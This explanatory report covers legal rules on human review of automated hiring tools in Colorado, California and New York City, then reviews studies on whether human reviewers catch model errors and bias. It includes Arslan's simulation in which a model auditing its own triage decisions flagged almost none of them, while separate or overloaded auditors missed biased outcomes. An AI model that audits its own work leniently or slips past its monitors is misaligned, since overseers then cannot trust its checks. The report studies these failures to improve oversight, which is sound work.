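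In October the department chose the second definition in a revised draft. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* but objected to the third condition. A trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the model, so agreement does not prove that the model influenced the reviewer. The Chamber argued that the condition penalised accuracy and gave employers less reason to pay for human review.

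A model and a recruiter can agree often because both are accurate. Suppose each judges 90 per cent of applicants correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of applicants even if the recruiter ignores the model. If both became more accurate, they would agree more and so trigger the presumption more often. But evidence can rebut the presumption, and a recruiter who made an independent assessment should have some.

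The department adopted its rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting consultant's commentary, quotes Rule 6.2 as presuming that a tool influenced a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process". In this account, agreement between the output and the decision is no longer part of the test, but an employer can use a departure from the output as evidence against the presumption.

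That meets the Chamber's objection more in form than in substance. Although agreement no longer triggers the presumption, disagreement still helps to rebut it, so an employer might be tempted to collect a few overrides as proof of independence.

The other evidence Staney lists is harder to fake. An employer can show that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so. The August draft did not mention time. Spending ten minutes on each of the firm's 100 shortlisted applications would take almost 17 hours, so a firm that bought the model to save that labour may struggle to prove that its recruiter read them.

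Staney also describes an example in Rule 6.3 in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no rebuttal.

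SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, argued that using automation to pick out accounts, applications or transactions for human review should not count as materially influencing the human decision. This is reasonable when the people selected for review lose nothing by it and everyone else gets a favourable result. The argument is weak for a hiring shortlist, because the applicants the model does not select are rejected. It does not fully hold for the DWP's model either, because being selected for review delayed people's payments.

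Privacy and consumer groups thought the drafts were too lenient. In October, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, called the proposed rules a positive step but objected, with two other groups, that some provisions would let organisations evade their responsibilities. Its lawyer Kara Williams told the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let users of these tools "continue to avoid responsibility". The adopted presumption partly addresses that concern, but an organisation that rebuts it does not have to offer the rejected person a review.

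### Review after a rejection

The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool. If it does, and the applicant is rejected, the employer must explain the tool's role within 30 days and offer "meaningful human review" on request, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. Under the statute, the reviewer must

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
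- have training for the task;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

The Chamber told the department that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override. That leaves out most of this list, including the two items most relevant to premise 5, that the reviewer consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. A recruiter could meet the Chamber's standard while reading only the model's summary or approving every ranking.

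A law firm's summary of the August draft (Ogletree, 2026) highlights the draft's emphasis on independent review. According to Staney, the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in the review and require the employer to confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

In the firm's case, this right would partly restore premise 1. Any of the 900 applicants the model removed could ask for a person to read their application. If one in ten asked, the recruiter would have 90 more applications to read. But the explanation can arrive 30 days after the rejection, and the review can take another 45 days, so the 10 posts may be filled before the review ends. The right is more useful to someone whose benefits have stopped, because an office can restore a payment more easily than an employer can create a vacancy. The right also depends on people asking for a review, and an applicant who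 believes the rejection was deserved probably won't.

The law deals with consistency mainly through records. A developer must tell its customers about updates likely to materially affect a tool's output. If a rejected applicant asks for the tool's version number, the employer must provide it, as long as there is one and the developer has supplied it. Both the developer and the employer must keep records for at least three years. These rules would help the firm discover that its model changed halfway through a hiring round, but the law does not require the two versions to give the same results. It also sets no selection rate or error rate that a tool must meet.

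Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, an organisation usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

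### Higher thresholds in California and New York City

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

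A slide from a 2026 privacy conference, IAPP's *Algorithmic Bosses*, gives the same requirements and adds that "rubber-stamping does not count". California's test resembles Colorado's list for meaningful review, but the two serve different purposes. In California, the rules don't apply to a tool if there is adequate human review before the decision. In Colorado, the review gives the employer evidence to rebut a presumption, and rejected applicants can request a further review if the rebuttal fails.

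California's rules also exclude businesses below certain thresholds for revenue and data use, while Colorado's cover organisations of any size. A covered Californian business must usually let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess applicants' ability to do a job, if the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. If such a tool rejects an applicant, they may have no right to human review, even though no person was involved in the decision.

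New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. In those cases, the employer must publish an independent bias audit less than a year old and notify candidates in advance.

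This definition leaves out some influential tools. Suppose the firm gives the model's score a weight of 30 per cent, and the recruiter's ratings of the CV and the interview 35 per cent each. The score is the least important criterion, so the firm needs no audit. Two applicants have equal CV ratings. One scores 10 points higher with the model, which adds 0.30 × 10 = 3 points to the total, and the other scores 5 points higher in the interview, which adds 0.35 × 5 = 1.75. The first applicant gets the job because of the model's score.

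Employers also judge for themselves whether the definition covers them. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, or decided that their recruiters' discretion exempted them. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that broke the law.

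Where it applies, however, Local Law 144 requires published figures on how a tool treats different groups, which neither Colorado's law nor California's privacy rules demand in this form. These figures can reveal a gap between groups that a reviewer could not see in any single file.

### One recruiter under each set of rules

The table applies these rules to the firm, assuming it is large enough for California's rules to cover it and is hiring where each rule applies. In the first case, the recruiter hires the top 10 people on the model's ranked list without reading anything else. In the second, the recruiter also reads the shortlisted CVs and interviews the candidates before choosing. The last column covers the 900 applicants the model removed before the recruiter saw the list.

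| Rules | Hires from the top of the list | Also reads CVs and interviews | The 900 removed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Presumed covered, but the firm can probably rebut this | Covered |
| California privacy rules | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter meets the three requirements | Covered, perhaps without an opt-out or appeal |
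| New York City | Covered | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter | Covered |

In each of the first two cases, a recruiter formally makes the final choice by picking 10 people from a list of 100. Most of the rules still treat the two cases differently because of what the recruiter read.

A firm could reduce its duties by recording more human activity than takes place. A recruiter can open a CV for two seconds or copy the model's reasons into a form, and either would look like independent review in the firm's records. Colorado's requirements of sufficient time and primary evidence make this harder, but an investigator would still have to determine whether the recruiter read a file or only opened it.

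### Discrimination law and the final choice

Employers remain subject to discrimination law even when human review takes their tools outside the rules on automated decisions. Under *Teal*, a US federal case, applicants can challenge a discriminatory screening stage even if the final result is balanced, and under *Staub*, also federal, an employer can still be liable when the final decision-maker is unbiased. Colorado's law states that neither using an automated tool nor complying with the law's own duties is a defence against liability for discrimination. Separate California employment regulations, in force since October 2025, cover systems that merely facilitate a human decision, including those that the state's privacy rules leave out.

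The leading American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is against the supplier of the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected all of his more than 100 job applications. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the central claims to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their role to Workday, which would make it their agent. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported his claim that no person had considered the application.

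In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The age claim also faces a legal obstacle. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age-discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, against practices that look neutral but have an unequal effect, though those decisions do not bind a court in California.

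Disparate-impact claims, which concern unequal effects, matter most for language models because they do not depend on intent. The federal government has largely stopped pursuing them. It has moved to withdraw its guidelines on adverse impact, and it told agencies in an April 2025 executive order to give such cases the lowest priority. But Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and a president or an agency cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue employers, and states can enforce their own laws, although an individual applicant rarely has the data to show that a model treats two groups differently.

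Colorado's law also divides liability between developers and employers. If a court finds that a decision influenced by a covered tool broke state discrimination law, it must assign fault according to each company's share in the violation. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as intended, and a contract generally cannot make one company cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. The law makes no separate provision for the employee who made the final choice. If the firm's model unlawfully screened out members of group B, the firm and its supplier would have to argue over their shares of the fault, and the recruiter's signature on the 10 job offers would not settle the matter.

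## How to test whether a review step works

An organisation can test premise 5 (the review really takes place) by measuring what its reviewers do. A record that a recruiter opened a file is not enough to show that the recruiter reviewed it. People disagree about whether organisations should have to pass such a test before they rely on reviewers.

### Who has the burden of proof

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that deal with such oversight. Most of the research it reviews suggests that people can't oversee algorithms in the way these policies assume. People tend to discount good advice, follow bad advice and override algorithms in the wrong cases. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it gives officials a false sense of security about tools they might otherwise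 reject and shifts the blame for errors to front-line staff.

Green would therefore bar an agency from using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions until it had justified the algorithm in writing and won public approval. If the plan relied on human oversight, the agency would need experimental evidence that people could oversee the algorithm, first from laypeople and then from the practitioners who would do the job. It would also have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

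Green gives the example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be good enough to justify the change.

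Defenders of these systems reply that unaided people are biased too, so the systems should be compared with the decisions people would make without them. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, which summarises an article by Rodman and Zwaan (2026), similarly recommends asking whether a clinician with AI does better than human reasoning alone. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, but answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its old practice in other ways.

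Comparing a person who uses a model with the model alone shows whether the person's review adds anything, while comparing them with a person working alone shows whether the model is worth introducing. Everett, Bunning and colleagues made both comparisons in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians who diagnosed written cases. The physicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources and 82 or 85 per cent with a customised GPT-4, depending on whether they or the model gave an opinion first. The model alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it. These results would give a hospital good reason to introduce the model, but no evidence that a physician's review improved its answers.

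An organisation that only wants to show it has improved on its old practice can reasonably use the first comparison. If it wants to hold its model to a lower standard because a person reviews the output, it needs the second comparison.

### Catching planted errors

An organisation can measure a catch rate directly by taking cases with known answers, putting errors into some of the model's outputs, and mixing these cases into the reviewers' ordinary work. It counts how many of the errors the reviewers correct, and removes the rest before they affect anyone. It also has to count how many correct outputs the reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

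Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch a share *c* of *m* planted errors, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

*c* ± 1.96·√[*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*]

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 46 to 74 per cent. If 80 per cent of the model's faults reach a reviewer, as before, the model could make between 1.6 and 2.4 times as many faults as an unreviewed model without letting more through, depending on where in that interval the true catch rate lies. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors. Comparing groups is harder, because with 25 errors in each group's files, a gap in catch rates of less than about 27 points could be due to chance.

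Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran a similar test using a model's own errors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6 per cent, interval 51 to 78).

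That figure leaves out the cases in which both the physician and the model started out wrong. The published counts imply that there were 44 of these, none of which ended with the right answer. The physicians therefore caught 31 of the model's 92 errors, or about a third. They had answered 48 of those 92 cases correctly before they saw the model's answer, so the advice lowered their accuracy when the model was wrong, although it raised their overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

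A test with many errors could also overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in everyday use. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time gives readers some chance to notice that it is unreliable. Reviewers may be less alert when errors are rare.

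Planted errors work best for faults that a reviewer can see in one file, such as a missing licence. They are less useful for bias that appears only across many choices, each defensible on its own.

### Override rates and time

An organisation can calculate override rates from its ordinary records, and Green recommends checking them for racial disparities. Equal override rates can hide unequal correction of errors. Suppose a model wrongly marks down 5 per cent of group A's applicants and 15 per cent of group B's. A recruiter who corrects 60 per cent of these errors in each group and adds none will override the model for 3 per cent of group A and 9 per cent of group B. If the recruiter instead overrides it for 3 per cent of each group, at least four-fifths of the errors against group B remain. The organisation therefore also needs to measure the share of errors that reviewers correct in each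 group. It should also separate overrides that help applicants from those that harm them.

The time a reviewer spends on each case can show that no real review took place. A recruiter who approves a two-page CV in four seconds has not read it. The average time can hide such cases. If 10 files get 20 minutes each and 90 get 10 seconds each, the average is still more than two minutes. The share of files that get less time than a proper review could plausibly take is more informative.

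A long review is weak evidence of careful checking, because simply reading the model's output also takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. The extra reading time could reflect careful checking or just more text to read.

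### Checking the rejected cases

None of these measurements covers the 900 applicants the firm's model rejects. To check those rejections, the firm could pick 100 of these applicants at random and mix their applications in with the shortlisted ones, without telling the recruiter which ones the model rejected. Those who pass the recruiter's reading would go on to an interview as usual. Their interview results would be better evidence than the recruiter's opinion for judging whether the model was right to reject them.

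This check also needs a large sample. If 3 of the 100 deserved a place on the shortlist, the best estimate would be 27 wrong rejections among the 900, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about 6 to 77. Even if the firm found no wrong rejections in the sample, there could still be about 27 among the 900. Pooling ten rounds of hiring with the same model would narrow the range to roughly 18 to 38 per round. That is a lot of extra reading for a firm that hires 10 people at a time, but a large employer or a benefits office could do it more easily.

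### Paired cases through the whole workflow

To test for bias, the firm can make two versions of each CV that differ only in the name or another sign of group membership, and send both through the model and then a recruiter. The two versions should go to different recruiters, assigned at random so that a strict recruiter does not always get the same group.

Only pairs with different results provide evidence of bias. If the group A version alone succeeds in *b* pairs and the group B version alone succeeds in *d* pairs, the test is

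z = (*b* − *d*)/√(*b* + *d*)

Suppose the firm tests 400 pairs, and only the group A version succeeds in 26 of them and only the group B version in 10. Then z is 16/6, or about 2.7, which chance would not easily explain. Apart from this gap of 16, the other 20 or so differences, about 10 in each direction, are ones an unbiased workflow might also produce. They would come from inconsistency, which the firm may also want to reduce.

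Testing the model alone would not show whether a recruiter favours group A or corrects the model. The firm should still keep the model's output for each pair, so that it can tell whether a gap appeared in that output or during the recruiter's review.

### Using a model to audit people

An organisation with records of many past decisions can run a paired test without asking its staff to judge anything twice. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the triage ratings recorded at Bordeaux University Hospital, using data from more than 140,000 admissions. The model matched the recorded ratings about as well as trained staff agree with each other in published studies. A second model then rewrote each patient's notes, changing the sex but keeping the medical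 details the same, and the researchers compared the first model's ratings for the two versions.

The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to get a less urgent rating than the male version (interval 0.9 to 1.3). In records from a US hospital database, the gap was 2.2 points (1.7 to 2.7). When the researchers removed all references to sex from the US records and retrained the model, the difference between men's and women's predicted ratings disappeared. In Bordeaux, the bias was clearest in cases that female nurses had rated and close to zero in those that male nurses had rated. This is some evidence that the model had learned the nurses' habits, since a fault in the model itself would be less likely to depend on who rated the patient.

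Guerra-Adames and colleagues stress that this does not establish bias at the bedside. The model receives only what the nurse wrote, so if nurses describe women's pain less fully, changing the sex in the notes will not reveal it. Rewriting the notes can also affect the results. When the researchers changed only the wording and left the patient's recorded sex alone, the predicted ratings became more urgent on balance, whether the change was from man to woman or from woman to man.

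The method is best used to decide where to look more closely. If the reviewers already use a model, their past decisions also reflect its advice, so an audit would have to include that advice in the training data to separate its influence from the reviewers' own judgment. The method would not help the firm in the running example, because its recruiter makes only 100 decisions in a round.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

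Reviewers may catch most of the bias in the cases they check and still miss a lot because they have too many cases to check them all. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) examined this in a simulated disaster in which patients competed for hospital beds. The patients in each pair had the same medical condition but differed in one irrelevant way, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. An outcome counted as biased if the two got different results.

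In one version of the simulation, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, assessed each patient, allocated the beds and audited its own decision in a single step. In the other, nine copies split the work, with four assessing patients, three allocating beds and two auditing the allocations. Arslan also varied how fast patients arrived, the number of beds, and whether the auditors could check every case or only one per time step. The study covered 2,304 pairs.

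Splitting the work among nine models made no measurable difference to how often bias occurred (6.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 6.9 per cent for a single model). But audit capacity made a large difference to how much of it went undetected. With the nine models, auditors missed 18.4 per cent of biased outcomes when they could check everything and 43.8 per cent when they could not. The overloaded auditors reviewed only 65.6 per cent of the biased cases and caught 85.7 per cent of those, so their overall catch rate was 56.2 per cent. An organisation that measured only how well its reviewers judged the cases they reviewed would have reported a catch rate of 85.7 per cent.

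Arslan then had the overloaded auditors start with the riskiest decisions, meaning those that denied treatment or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected characteristic. Coverage rose to 91.7 per cent with no extra capacity. The overall catch rate rose from 56.2 to 79.2 per cent, but this could be due to chance because the comparison involved only a few dozen biased pairs.

The main limitation is that the auditors were models, which do not get tired or start to skim. Arslan expected overload to worsen their judgement, as research on human auditors under time pressure suggested, but it did not. Human reviewers might both skip cases and judge the others less carefully. The simulation also used a single, rather old model. Still, it shows why an organisation should report how many cases its reviewers read as well as how often they are right.

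### Judging before seeing the output

If measurements show that reviewers miss too much, an organisation can try having them record their own judgement before they see the model's. Green mentions this as a promising way to improve how people use algorithms, but the trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage. Physicians who gave their opinion first scored 82 per cent, and those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

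The model was usually right in that trial, so deferring to it helped. The trial included no planted errors, which might have changed the results. The physicians also influenced the model. In a sample of cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, and 3 per cent when the model did. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the physician's answer out of the model's input.

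Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered before seeing the model's answer, but still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing a wrong one. Recording their first answers makes it possible to measure how the model changed their decisions.

### Explanations

Explanations can make bad advice more convincing, even though they are meant to help reviewers recognise it. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), many studies found that explanations made people worse at judging when to rely on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

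The form of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some of the radiologists had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms.

| What radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model's main diagnosis | Gain over no help, in points (95% interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
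|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors, but the last column only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made the model more accurate, which explains part of the gain, though some advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The evidence is clearer that over-reliance was much higher when the model gave a list of alternatives, even though such a list might be expected to encourage thought.

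Citations have a similar drawback. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who started out wrong adopted the model's correct answer 77 per cent of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent when they did not. But when the model was wrong, physicians who started out right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model, and in 23 of 25 if they did not. The physicians themselves rated the sources, so some may have rated a source as supportive because the model's answer had already persuaded them.

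### Warnings and training

A warning can prompt reviewers to slow down where an error is likely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the advice alone (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

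This is one of the more encouraging results for human review. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light would also not warn about an error all the models shared, and Kim and colleagues found that shared errors are common. The evidence on bias is weaker, since Wilson and colleagues gave some participants an implicit-association test and found only a suggestive effect.

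Training alone does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases, with deliberate errors in three, and the others received the same advice without the errors. The first group scored 14 points lower (interval 8.3 to 19.7), although consulting the advice was voluntary and only about 70 per cent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, scores on the cases with errors fell by about 28 points. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

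### A second reviewer

Little direct evidence exists on adding a second person to check a language model's output, but simple arithmetic shows that the rule for combining two opinions matters. The firm's recruiter removes 12 of the 20 weak candidates on the shortlist and 4 of the 80 good ones. Suppose a second recruiter has the same error rates and judges independently. Together they would remove about 17 weak candidates and 8 good ones if either can remove a candidate, but only about 7 weak candidates and almost no good ones if both must agree.

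The real gain would be smaller if both recruiters saw the same misleading summary, or if the second knew the first's decision and just agreed. Separating the auditor from the decision-maker made a large difference in Arslan's simulation. A model auditing its own decisions flagged fewer than 1 per cent of them, while a separate auditor flagged 7 to 62 per cent, depending on the policy it was checking. Some of those flags may have been false alarms.

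Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for any override. Green lists this requirement among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. The rule could stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the model easier than overriding it. An organisation could avoid that by sending a second reviewer a random sample of all decisions, including those where the first reviewer accepted the model's output.
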